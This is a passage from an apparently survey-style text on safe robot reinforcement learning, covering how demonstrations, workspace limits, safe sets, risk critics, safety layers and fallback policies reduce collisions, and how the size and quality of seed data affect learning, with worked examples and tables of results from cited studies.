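Sun and colleagues counted collisions in a simulator. Their arm had already practised for about a million steps with a small obstacle. They then replaced the obstacle with a larger one, which the old policy hit, and trained for another 150,000 steps. Each run had 3,000 episodes, and they counted those in which a gripper finger touched the obstacle or a wall.

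One group of learners added an imitation loss to the actor. The researchers' own method has two actors. One copies the demonstrations, while the other learns from reward and controls the arm. The critic uses both actors' proposed actions to compute its targets, so the demonstrations affect the reward-trained actor only through the critic.

| Demonstrations | Two actors | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|
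| Human, reaching the goal | 124–134 | 425–514 |
| Human, stopping short of the goal | 246–319 | 1,303–1,375 |
| From a program, poor quality | 149–171 | 728–831 |

Each range gives the averages for two versions of the method, over six runs each. Without demonstrations, the average was 422 contacts. The same ten successful human demonstrations could reduce contacts by about 70% or slightly increase them, depending on how the learner used the demonstrations. With the incomplete demonstrations, the imitation loss more than tripled the number of contacts.

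Training became unstable in 10 of the 12 runs with an imitation loss, although the incomplete demonstrations were free of contact and safe behaviour would be expected from the proximity argument. The demonstrations never reached the goal, so the imitation loss pulled the actor towards them while the reward pulled it towards the goal.

The two-actor method was not safer in every scene. When Sun and colleagues replaced the obstacle with a tall box, the method averaged 785 episodes with contact, compared with 134 for a learner with an imitation loss. The methods also mixed demonstrations into their training batches differently, so the imitation loss alone may not explain the difference. Every learner started from an experienced policy, so the run without demonstrations was not a cold start.

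### Workspace limits, soft contact and the stop button

On real arms, seed data are rarely the only protection. The simplest addition is a limit on where the gripper can go. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to insert a plug while keeping the gripper within a space 6 centimetres wide, 6 centimetres deep and 17 centimetres high. The gripper could rotate by only about half a degree in either direction. Even random actions can't do much harm under these limits, because the arm can't reach most of its surroundings.

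Speed limits reduce the force of an impact. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. A slower arm also gives a person more time to stop it.

Compliant control makes contact softer by treating the distance to the target position like a stretched spring:

force = stiffness × distance to the target

If a bad action sets the target 2 centimetres below the tabletop, the arm presses on the table with 40 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, but with 4 newtons at 200 newtons per metre. The softer arm follows its commands less accurately, which makes precise insertion harder. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) combines demonstrations, human corrections, a compliance mechanism and force limits that adapt during training.

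A person supervising the robot can catch mistakes that no one anticipated. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along pavements and took over whenever it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. This happened 1,926 times in 17.4 kilometres, or about once every 9 metres. The robot then learned to predict which actions would lead to a takeover, and planned to avoid them.

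On new pavements, it drove an average of 87.5 metres between takeovers. A policy cloned from the same recordings, without the last stretch before each takeover, averaged 13.4 metres. Data about failures were therefore very valuable, but collecting them was acceptable only because a person was there to intervene, and that person was the main source of the robot's safety during those 17.4 kilometres.

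A demonstration can take over part of this job. Liu and colleagues studied when people have to intervene in HIL-SERL, the method that trained the dashboard-installing arms. Sometimes the arm oscillated around one spot. Sometimes wrong value estimates drove it away from the target, or it approached an obstacle or got stuck against the object. Their system, AutoSERL, responds automatically with the help of a single demonstration:

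1. The operator records the demonstration well clear of obstacles.
2. During training, the program measures the distance between the gripper and a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward with time.
3. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres away, the program moves it to within 5 millimetres of the nearest point, unless that would take it backwards.
4. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
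5. Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, the program switches them off.

This limits the deviation directly, whatever the value of L. On six real tasks, the final policies succeeded in all 50 test trials after 8 to 45 minutes of training. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL succeeded in 20 trials on one task, six on another and none on the other four. The way the system used the demonstration mattered far more than the number of demonstrations.

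When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery step but kept pulling the gripper towards the path, the arm learned more slowly and less reliably than with SERL. The path could lead the arm into positions where it almost jammed, and without the recovery step it had no help getting out. Liu and colleagues measured success and interventions but not collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the system prevented.

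These protections make the effect of seed data hard to measure. Suppose an arm makes 40 hard contacts during training with neither demonstrations nor tight limits, ten with demonstrations alone, four with tight limits alone and two with both. Demonstrations then prevent 30 contacts when the limits are loose, but only two when they are tight. The demonstrations would seem to hardly matter in a study that used tight limits throughout, but if a study compared only the arm that had both with the arm that had neither, the full reduction of 38 might be attributed to the demonstrations.

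Asayesh and colleagues avoided the second mistake by giving every method the same boxes and reset rules. Their results still apply only to those boxes, and a tighter box could raise the number of violations while making the arm safer. The effect of human corrections is even harder to separate from the effect of the data, because each correction both stops a dangerous movement and becomes a new training example.

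A clean test would need all four combinations of tight or loose limits, with or without demonstrations. A warm start is meant to avoid combining loose limits with no demonstrations on hardware, so researchers would probably have to test that combination in a simulator.

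## How can seed data be turned into explicit safety limits?

Seed data can be used to build a safety limit that the program checks before every action. The limit may be a set of states in which every plan has to end, an estimate of how likely an action is to lead to failure, or a rule for handing control to a cautious policy. Staying close to the demonstrations also makes early accidents less likely, but nothing enforces it, and a hand-set workspace box doesn't account for how fast the robot approaches a wall.

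These limits offer different levels of assurance. A theorem holds whenever its assumptions do. A probability estimate is only as good as the learned model that produces it. An observed violation rate comes from past experiments and may not carry over to a new task. A method with a theorem can still have only an observed rate on the robot, because the version that runs on hardware often doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

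### Ending every plan where an earlier run succeeded

MPC plans only a short way ahead, so a race car can speed towards a bend that its plans don't yet include and then be unable to brake in time. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) prevent this by adding a constraint that every plan must end in a state the robot visited during an earlier successful run. The robot has already reached the goal from that state, so it can do so again.

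The method is for tasks that start from the same state every time. At each step, the controller solves

minimise J(x_N) + Σ h(x_k, u_k), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), the limits on states and actions, and x_N ∈ S

The stage cost h, the model f and the horizon N have the same roles as in ordinary MPC. S contains every state visited in the successful runs so far, and J(x_N) is the lowest cost any of those runs incurred in going from x_N to the goal.

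Suppose a car drives along a straight 10-metre track. Once a second it can change its speed by up to 1 metre per second, and each change takes effect a second later. The controller plans three seconds ahead. In the seed run, the car passes every metre mark at 1 metre per second and stops at the end. On the next run, the controller can plan to speed up to 2 metres per second, hold that speed and slow down again, so that the car reaches the 5-metre mark at 1 metre per second in three seconds instead of five. This plan is allowed because it ends in a recorded state. A plan that ends at 2 metres per second is forbidden, because the car has not yet stopped from such a state in any run. Once the faster run succeeds, its states join S, and later plans can end at higher speeds.

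Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the controller always has an acceptable plan. After the first action, the car is exactly where the model predicted, so the rest of the old plan still works. That plan ends in a recorded state, and the log contains the action the car took there. Adding this action to the end gives a new plan of full length that also ends in a recorded state. The same argument applies at every later step. Their design also ensures that no run does worse on the controller's objective than the one before.

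The seed data must contain at least one complete run that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. The run can be slow, and for a race car Rosolia and Borrelli suggest using a controller that follows a path at very low speed. The theorem also requires the model to match the robot exactly, which is harder to satisfy. If the real car brakes less than predicted and reaches the 5-metre mark at 1.2 metres per second, it is no longer in a recorded state and the proof doesn't apply. Rosolia and Borrelli ran their tests in simulation.

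### Safe sets around demonstrations

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea to robots with unknown dynamics. SAVED learns a model and a value function from demonstrations, and treats any state within a distance α of a state recorded in a successful run as safe. The demonstrations can be inefficient and can come from imprecise remote control or a hand-tuned controller, but they must satisfy the constraints. An engineer also has to supply a function that checks whether a state breaks a constraint, since successful demonstrations don't show where the forbidden region begins.

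At each step, the planner works as follows:

1. It samples many action sequences and simulates each one several times with an ensemble of five networks, as PETS does.
2. It discards a sequence if more than a fraction 1 − β of its simulated trajectories break a constraint. With β = 0.9 and 20 trajectories, three violations are too many.
3. It discards a sequence if any of its simulated trajectories ends outside the safe set.
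4. It favours the remaining sequences with the lowest predicted cost, refines them, and applies the first action of the best one.

The robot can leave the safe set as long as its plan leads back in. When it completes the task by a faster route, the states on that route join the set.

α can be too small or too large. Suppose the predicted end points of a plan scatter around a recorded state along one direction, with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. If α is 2 millimetres, each simulated trajectory has about a 31% chance of ending close enough, and the chance that all 20 do is less than one in a billion, so the planner would reject almost every plan. If α is 15 millimetres, such a plan passes about 95% of the time. But if the demonstrator passed 10 millimetres from a wall, the safe set extends into the wall, and only the separate constraint check keeps the robot out.

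SAVED therefore estimates the probability of failure. The parameter β limits the share of simulated trajectories that fail, but the real share can be higher if the model is wrong. The limit also applies to each plan separately, so the risk over a whole training run can exceed 1 − β.

The hardware test used the da Vinci surgical robot, which is difficult to control precisely. SAVED started from inefficient human demonstrations of a knot-tying task and substantially improved on them within 15 training iterations. Over the first 50 iterations, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. Thananjeyan and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it reaches the goal without violating a constraint. A failed attempt could have missed the goal or violated a constraint, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often the robot violated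 one.

Measuring the distance to recorded states worked for SAVED because its tasks had fewer than 17 state variables. It works badly with camera images, where a small change in lighting can alter thousands of pixels while the robot stands still. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) compress each image, as a world model does, and train a classifier on the result to decide whether a state belongs to the safe set. They tested the method on three simulated tasks and on a physical robot that routed a cable. The safe set depends on the compression as well as on the demonstrations, so if the compression loses a thin cable or a small obstacle, the classifier can't take it into account.

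### Learning risk from examples of failure

Safe sets come from successful runs. *Recovery RL* (2020) instead uses recorded violations to learn which regions are dangerous before the robot starts practising. Balakrishna's thesis, *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning* (2022), accordingly classes SAVED and LS3 as learning from suboptimal demonstrations and Recovery RL as learning from negative demonstrations.

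Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy pursues only reward, while the recovery policy tries only to avoid violations. A risk critic decides which of them acts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, write the critic's training target as

c + (1 − c) × γ_s × Q_risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the transition breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ_s discounts later violations. With γ_s = 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot eventually breaks a constraint. The robot takes the task policy's action if that action's risk is below a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

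Suppose an arm is pushing a cup towards the edge of a table, and γ_s is 0.8. An action has a risk of 1 if it sends the cup over the edge, 0.8 if it makes a fall certain one step later, 0.64 if two steps later, and 0.51 if three steps later. With ε = 0.6, the recovery policy takes over when the fall is two steps away. With ε = 0.3, it takes over when the fall is five steps away, which gives it more time to save the cup but blocks many useful pushes near the edge.

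Demonstrations without violations can't train this critic. If no recorded transition has c = 1, a critic that estimates zero risk everywhere fits the data perfectly, and the recovery policy never takes over. The seed data must include the relevant kind of violation and enough of the preceding steps to show how it comes about. Someone therefore has to cause failures on purpose, in a simulator or under conditions where they do little damage. A supervisor's interventions could replace these deliberate failures, as they did for the wheeled robot on pavements.

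In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk under the task policy, which makes the critic too cautious early in training. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are dangerous and never learns to use them. Their critic estimates the risk under the recovery policy instead, so a state counts as dangerous only if the recovery policy can't save the robot from there. They prove that, with an optimal recovery policy, their method allows at least as many task policies as Recovery RL does.

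They also prove a stronger result for systems without randomness. A dead end is a state from which every policy leads to a violation, such as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. If every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, setting ε = γ_s^H keeps the robot out of dead ends. The theorem assumes the risk values are correct, but a critic trained on a finite log only estimates them.

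In the hardware test of Recovery RL, a robot used camera images to avoid obstacles. The method traded off task successes and constraint violations three times as efficiently as earlier methods in this test, and 2 to 20 times as efficiently in six simulated domains. These figures compare observed ratios of successes to violations. Such a ratio can improve through more successes as well as fewer violations, so the hardware result doesn't mean that the robot had a third as many accidents.

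### Correcting one action at a time

A safety layer makes the smallest change to the learner's action that satisfies a constraint. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train it on logged transitions before reinforcement learning begins. They assume that the robot can measure a safety signal c, such as a temperature or its position relative to a wall, which must stay at or below a limit C. A small network takes the state s and outputs a vector g(s), which describes how strongly each part of the action affects the signal:

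c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa

If the learner proposes an action μ, the corrected action is

a* = μ − λg, where λ = max{0, (c + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg}

Suppose a gripper is 8 centimetres along an axis that leads to a wall, and the limit is 10. The network outputs g = (3, 1), and the learner's proposed action is μ = (0.8, 0.6). The predicted position is 8 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 11, which is 1 centimetre too far. Since gᵀg = 10, λ is 0.1, and the corrected action is (0.5, 0.5). The predicted position is then 8 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10, which is at the limit. If the original prediction had been within the limit, λ would have been zero and the action would not have changed.

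The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time. With several constraints, the program calculates λ for each and corrects only for the largest. In a corner, correcting for one wall can break the limit for another. Suppose the second wall's signal is at 9.2, also with a limit of 10, and g = (−3, 5). The original action would bring it to 9.8, but the corrected one brings it to 10.2. Dalal and colleagues saw no such problem in their simulated corners. For constraints that often conflict, they suggest combining the signals into one, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

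The layer predicts only one step ahead, so the limit needs a margin for inertia. A car that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop, but at 60 commands a second it moves only about 3 centimetres per step. If the limit is the wall itself, the layer starts correcting the action far too late to prevent a collision. Dalal and colleagues therefore placed the limits slightly inside the real boundaries.

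This method needs transitions that show what different actions do in similar states, but it doesn't need a skilled driver or recorded crashes. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending each episode at the first violation. When they instead held one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer performed worse, so low prediction error on the log is a poor test of the limit. Human demonstrations could have a similar weakness. If the operator always slows down near the wall, the log contains no examples of fast commands there.

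In four simulated tasks with ten runs each, the safety layer prevented all violations in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. Penalising the learner for approaching the boundary still left many violations. The projection is exact for the linear model, but no theorem bounds that model's error on a real robot, so the simulation results don't guarantee zero violations there.

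### Falling back on a cautious policy

The race-car method that Wendl and colleagues call SOOPER hands control to a fallback policy when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, would exceed a budget. The estimate adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost at every step:

cost + λσ

Here σ measures how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used up 4, and the discount factor at this point is 0.5. The models predict a further cost of 6 if the fallback policy controls the robot after the next action, and the uncertainty penalties add 8. The total is 4 + 0.5 × 14 = 11, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. When additional data have reduced the penalties to 4, the total is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the robot takes the learner's action.

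When SOOPER trains the learner inside its model, however, it adds a bonus for this same uncertainty, which encourages the learner to plan routes through uncertain states. The pessimistic check then limits how far the real car follows those routes. The car collects data near the limit of what the check allows, which reduces the uncertainty, so the check then allows the car to go further.

A simulated run ends whenever the check would call the fallback policy. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid a takeover if it can do better safely. In two simulated tasks, costs stayed high when Wendl and colleagues removed this rule. With the rule, the robot used the fallback policy less often as training continued.

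The theorem requires the fallback policy to stay within the budget in every model consistent with the prior knowledge. From any state, the policy's expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. If the fallback policy comes from seed data, those data have to support both claims, including in states that the learner reaches but the guide controller never did. On the car, neural networks supplied the error estimates that the theorem relies on, and nothing proved that these estimates were wide enough. The hardware runs that stayed within budget are therefore consistent with the theorem, which did not guarantee them.

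Because the budget applies to the expected cost, it can also allow a rare disaster. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 900 in the next has an average cost of 9, which satisfies a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states as future work.

The experiment with ten minutes of recorded driving shows that real data can replace the simulator for training the fallback policy. But a policy trained in simulation drove the car during the recording, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person's driving would be cautious or varied enough.

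In a simulated navigation task with a smaller goal than before, a simpler, hand-written fallback policy that just brakes also kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER's fallback policy. SOOPER's policy had learned to reach the larger goal, so each takeover also moved the robot towards useful states.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

A penalty for uncertainty can be much larger than necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M possible versions of the dynamics and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each one:

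J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ, for m = 1, …, M

Here J_c is the expected total cost, f_m is one sampled version of the dynamics, d is the budget and Δ is a safety margin. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the real dynamics. The margin covers the remaining difference, so a policy that meets the limit in every sample also stays within budget under the real dynamics. The theorem assumes that the real dynamics differ from a prior model by a known, limited amount, and that some policy is safe for all dynamics within that amount.

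The sufficient number of samples is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ)))

where δ is the allowed probability that no sample is close enough, n is the number of state variables, B limits the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness increases. Suppose ½B² + φ equals 2 and δ is 0.05. Three state variables then require about 1,200 samples, and seven require about 3.6 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their small simulated tasks and five networks on a real race car. They state that the version with neural networks doesn't inherit the theorems. Even their main small-scale experiments used a faster sampling procedure that the theory doesn't cover.

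They tested the method on the kind of car and obstacle task that Wendl and colleagues used. A safe but suboptimal policy first collected 25,000 real transitions for training the models and critics. In three runs of 75 online episodes each, the car earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its budget, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that enforced the constraint only on the average of the cost estimates had higher costs during training, which supports checking every model separately. The hardware test didn't compare sampling with SOOPER's penalty, so it doesn't show that sampling is better.

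The two methods also explore differently. Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty instead of using a bonus. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest expected reward already meets it. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet it any longer.

### Letting demonstrations set the exploration noise

Several demonstrations of one task usually differ more in free space than near a narrow opening. Padalkar, Stulp and colleagues (2025), in *Towards safe and efficient learning in the wild*, use this variation to decide how far the robot may explore at each point. Their method, Kernelized Guided RL, fits an average trajectory to the demonstrations and lets the learner propose changes to it. For a single position at a single moment, and without a smaller regularising term, the resulting change is

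actual change = βv / (1 + βv) × proposed change

where v is the variance among the demonstrations and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1 per square millimetre and the learner proposes a change of 5 millimetres. If the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, v is 4 and the robot moves by 4 millimetres. Near a socket, where the standard deviation might be 0.1 millimetres, it moves by only 0.05.

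Kernelized Guided RL also enforces hard limits on the planned position. An engineer sets these limits by hand, so they don't depend on the demonstrations. In a simulated task with a narrow passage, ordinary residual learning often hit the walls, while Kernelized Guided RL didn't. A residual learner with a safety filter avoided the walls too, but someone had to specify where they were. Kernelized Guided RL avoided them because the nine demonstrations varied little in the passage.

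Padalkar and colleagues used five hand-guided demonstrations of a real robot arm plugging in and locking a cable connector. The average trajectory failed because it didn't account for contact or small errors in the arm's position. With sideways movement limited to 2 millimetres in each direction, the robot learned the task in about 45 episodes, and contact forces decreased. The experiment didn't compare learners on hardware, so it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the demonstrations and how much from the hard limits.

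Using demonstration variance to limit exploration requires seed data that vary where exploration is harmless and agree where it is dangerous. Five similar demonstrations may also agree because of the operator's habits, in which case the method would restrict exploration unnecessarily. The optimisation mathematically guarantees the hard limits, but only for the planned positions. The protection from demonstration variance has been observed but not proven.

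Limits on position also do not restrict acceleration. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) found that Kernelized Guided RL made a real arm jump between positions, which caused high accelerations. A smoother version plans the next positions based partly on recent ones, but in simulation it took longer to learn to avoid an obstacle because it explored more gradually.

### When a limit is too tight or too loose

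Each of these methods has a setting that trades freedom against protection.

| Setting | If it is too tight | If it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Distance α around recorded states | The planner finds no acceptable plan | The set includes states from which the robot can't finish safely |
| Risk threshold ε | The recovery policy keeps interrupting the task | It takes over when a violation is already unavoidable |
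| Margin inside a physical boundary | The robot can't use part of its workspace | The robot can't stop in time |
| Uncertainty penalty λ | The fallback policy does most of the driving | An overconfident prediction lets a harmful action through |
| Exploration allowed by demonstration variance | The robot can't find a correction that the demonstrations lack | Exploration pushes it into obstacles |

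A limit can also be so tight that it keeps the robot from collecting the data that would justify loosening it. If the car may never pass the tyres faster than the driver did, it never learns whether it could. The safe-set methods avoid this by checking where a plan ends and letting it pass through new states on the way. SOOPER and the sampling method seek out uncertain states within their limits. In both cases the robot takes some risk to expand the limit, and how much depends on the model's accuracy just outside the data.

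Starting with a tight limit and relaxing it as real data accumulate is usually better on hardware, because slower training is easier to recover from than a damaged robot. Wendl and colleagues provide some support for this in simulation. SOOPER reached near-optimal performance within the budget from each of three fallback policies with different degrees of caution. In another task, a larger uncertainty penalty made the robot satisfy the constraint more consistently without a large loss of reward, though smaller penalties gave higher performance.

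Relaxing a limit by adding states to the safe set can also be a mistake, because the policy may later be unable to finish the task from states where it once succeeded. SAVED therefore removes very old states from its safe set.

Gradual expansion also can't reach every good policy. Suppose the demonstrator always passed a tyre on the left, but the route on the right is faster. If the car changes its route in small steps, some of the routes in between lead straight into the tyre. In their guarantee, Vignola and colleagues therefore compare the final policy only with policies the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A separate demonstration on the right would give the learner a safe starting point there.

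## How do the size and quality of the seed data affect learning?

One demonstration to the right of the tyre would give the race car a route that another hundred on the left could not. The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to their value, and it helps to keep four properties of seed data apart:

- Size is the number of transitions. Twenty demonstrations of 100 steps contain 2,000.
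- Success is how many of the trajectories reach the goal, and how directly.
- Coverage is how much of the states and actions that a good policy needs appears in the data.
- Consistency is how similarly the guide controller acts in similar situations. An operator who always lifts a mug by the handle is consistent. One who sometimes takes it by the rim is not, even if both ways work.

A dataset can be strong in one of these qualities and weak in another. The excavator's sine-wave data covered many joint movements but didn't demonstrate any skill. An operator who repeats the same successful insertion 100 times produces consistent data, but only for one starting position.

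### When 20 demonstrations are better than 100

Suppose a socket can be anywhere along a 20-centimetre strip, and one demonstration lets the robot handle any socket within 5 millimetres of the recorded position. If an operator records 100 demonstrations within one 2-centimetre stretch, they cover at most 3 centimetres, or 15% of the strip. Twenty demonstrations spaced 1 centimetre apart can cover the whole strip.

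If the operator places the socket at random, each demonstration still covers about 5% of the strip, but some overlap. Twenty then cover about 64% on average (1 − 0.95²⁰), and another 80 fill most of the gaps, raising coverage to more than 99%. If the socket can also move 20 centimetres in the other direction, covering the whole area takes 400 evenly spaced demonstrations instead of 20. Real networks generalise less predictably than this, but the number of demonstrations required depends heavily on how much the task varies.

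*Reinforced Imitation* (Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of how the number and variety of demonstrations affect learning. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a target using a laser range-finder and no map. A conventional planner with a map supplied either 10 or 1,000 demonstrations on a simple map, or 1,000 on a complex one. The cloned policy then continued learning on three other maps with constrained policy optimisation, an on-policy method that limits the expected number of crashes per episode.

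Policies that started from more demonstrations, or from demonstrations on more complex maps, learned faster and performed better in the end. The policy that started from 1,000 demonstrations on the complex map reached its target in 79% of 200 test runs on two unfamiliar maps. But the first few demonstrations made the biggest difference. When the only reward was for reaching the target, a policy trained without demonstrations mostly learned to avoid collisions and seldom reached the target. With ten demonstrations, it reached the target in the vast majority of cases.

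Pretrained policies needed about 80% less reinforcement learning to match one trained from a cold start. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimate that their full training run corresponds to around 100 days of real driving, so a fifth of it would still take about 20 days. Every pretrained policy, even those given more demonstrations, became worse at reaching the target at first because the crash limit dominated the early updates.

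The researchers then tested finished policies on a real robot, five times each. The policy trained with 1,000 complex demonstrations never crashed, and neither did one trained with ten simple demonstrations and the sparse reward. Another policy trained with ten demonstrations but a more detailed reward averaged 0.8 crashes per run. Five runs are too few to rank these policies. None of the learning took place on the physical robot.

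### How far more demonstrations help on a real arm

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) varied the number of demonstrations used to train a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The study used no reinforcement learning, so its results show how good an initial policy would be before the online phase. Each larger dataset included all the smaller ones, and the ball positions varied at random. The table compares ACT, an imitation method trained from scratch, with π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model.

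| Demonstrations | ACT, successes out of 40 | π0.5, successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but had no measurable benefit with 100 or more. In the recordings, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations usually closed its gripper where there was no ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most attempts but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely made either mistake. Reaching improved before grasping, as we would expect if new demonstrations first fill gaps between ball positions and then refine the movement.

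The levelling-off after 100 demonstrations is harder to interpret because Cowling used the same number of training steps for every dataset. The network therefore trained on each frame about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12, and longer training might have raised the result in the last row.

More data also did not fix a flaw that every demonstration shared. The recordings began with a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. After training on them, Diffusion Policy, another imitation method, never started moving the arm in 106 of 110 episodes, including 18 of the 20 after training on 200 demonstrations. With the idle start cut from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 episodes. ACT and π0.5 always started, even though they were trained on the uncut recordings, so the harm from a flaw in the data also depends on the learning method.

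### More demonstrations or more practice?

Instead of collecting more demonstrations for a warm start, one can let the robot practice for a few more minutes. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, compared the two options on a real arm. They cloned policies from 20 and from 100 demonstrations. Their method, Res-HIL, froze the policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and learned corrections to it, while an operator stepped in when failure or damage seemed likely. They repeated each training run three times and tested the resulting policies from 50 starting positions.

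| Task | Cloned from 20 | Cloned from 100 | 20 plus practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, small misalignment | 36% | 84% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, larger misalignment | 28% | 60% | 96% |
| Fit a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 88% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 100% |

Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the lid and 60 for the cable, so the last 80 would have taken roughly 24, 36 and 48 minutes. Practice was limited to 20 minutes on the easier peg task and 45 on the others. Overall, it took about as long as recording the last 80 demonstrations and gave better results on every task, but an operator had to watch and correct the robot.

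Those corrections are also new data, recorded where the policy was failing. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the loss term that trains the corrections to match human actions, success on the easier peg task fell from 100% to 20%. The experiment compares demonstrations with practice, but it doesn't show how Res-HIL would have done with 100 demonstrations, so it doesn't compare a small warm start with a large one.

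A larger dataset did not make up for a learning method that used it poorly. ResFiT, the residual method that had worked on a humanoid, started from 100 demonstrations. A policy cloned from the same number succeeded in 60% to 92% of trials, but ResFiT finished at 4% on one task and zero on the rest. The researchers ran this comparison themselves with short training times, so it is weak evidence against ResFiT in general. HIL-SERL, which learns the whole policy instead of a correction, started from the same 20 demonstrations as Res-HIL. These were enough for it to do well on the three short insertion tasks, but it never completed the cable task, which is longer and has two stages.

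AutoSERL needed only one demonstration per task, which could be clumsy. In one test, Liu and colleagues recorded a plug insertion that took 99 steps, and the trained policy needed 54. HIL-SERL started from 20 demonstrations and had a person's help during training, yet AutoSERL reached perfect success at least as quickly on five of six tasks. But every episode in these tests began from the same position, so the demonstration had little variation to cover. When Liu and colleagues let the plug's starting position vary by 3 centimetres, their program made up for the recording's limited coverage by planning a path from each new position to the start of the demonstration. They also note that one trajectory is not enough for recovery when a task can go wrong in many ways.

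In simulated studies that vary only the number of demonstrations, adding more also helps most when there are few. In *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), one successful demonstration was enough for the learner to solve tasks with sparse rewards, and 5, 10 or 50 made it converge faster. *ExpertGen* (2026) used reinforcement learning to refine policies cloned from imperfect demonstrations of four manipulation tasks. Results hardly changed between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, but average success dropped to 58.2% with 50.

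Pretraining on too little data can make later learning slower than no pretraining at all. Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, trained a network to predict which action takes a walking robot from one state to the next, then built it into the actor and critic. The training data came from exploration in a simulator and contained no task demonstrations. Of four dataset sizes, the largest, with seven million samples, gave the fastest later learning on two climbing tasks. With 7,000 or 70,000 samples, the robot learned more slowly than with random initial weights, probably because the network had memorised its few examples. The pretraining taught general knowledge of the robot's body, so the result doesn't imply that 7,000 transitions from successful insertions would harm learning.

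### Four million samples to roll a tyre

A controller can produce far more data than an operator. In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues tested how much of it a learner needs. They gave Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, four tasks: walking to a target, pushing a box, standing a tyre upright and rolling it. They also had G1, a humanoid, push a box. They generated the MPC data and ran the reinforcement learning in simulation.

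The sampling-based MPC controller used a detailed cost function with terms such as the distance from the gripper to the object. The learner's reward was 0 at the goal and −1 at every other step, with a large penalty for a crash. Training with the controller's data brought success rates in simulation close to 100% on all of the complex tasks, on which the learner otherwise made no progress.

Schuck and colleagues then reduced the dataset from millions of samples to hundreds of thousands, which had little effect on walking to a target. More complex tasks needed more data, and tyre rolling needed at least about four million samples. Their explanation is that a complex task passes through a wider range of states, and the critic needs data on all of them before its estimates can guide the actor.

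One graphics processor produced those four million samples in four hours. At the controller's 50 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 22 hours of uninterrupted motion to collect as many. The four million figure is also a poor guide to how much seed data a real arm needs, because the simulated learner's replay buffer was so large. It held nearly 17 million transitions, and early in training half of them came from the controller. A real arm may collect only tens of thousands in its whole run, so a few thousand seed transitions, such as the 2,000 or so in 20 demonstrations, can make up a large share of its buffer.

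Schuck and colleagues lowered the quality of the data by having the controller sample fewer plans at each step, which made it less likely to find a good one. This had little effect on most tasks, but success at tyre rolling fell. The program discarded every failed episode, so even the poorer datasets contained only trajectories that reached the goal. The test therefore shows that a learner can tolerate inefficient successes, but not what happens when the data include failures.

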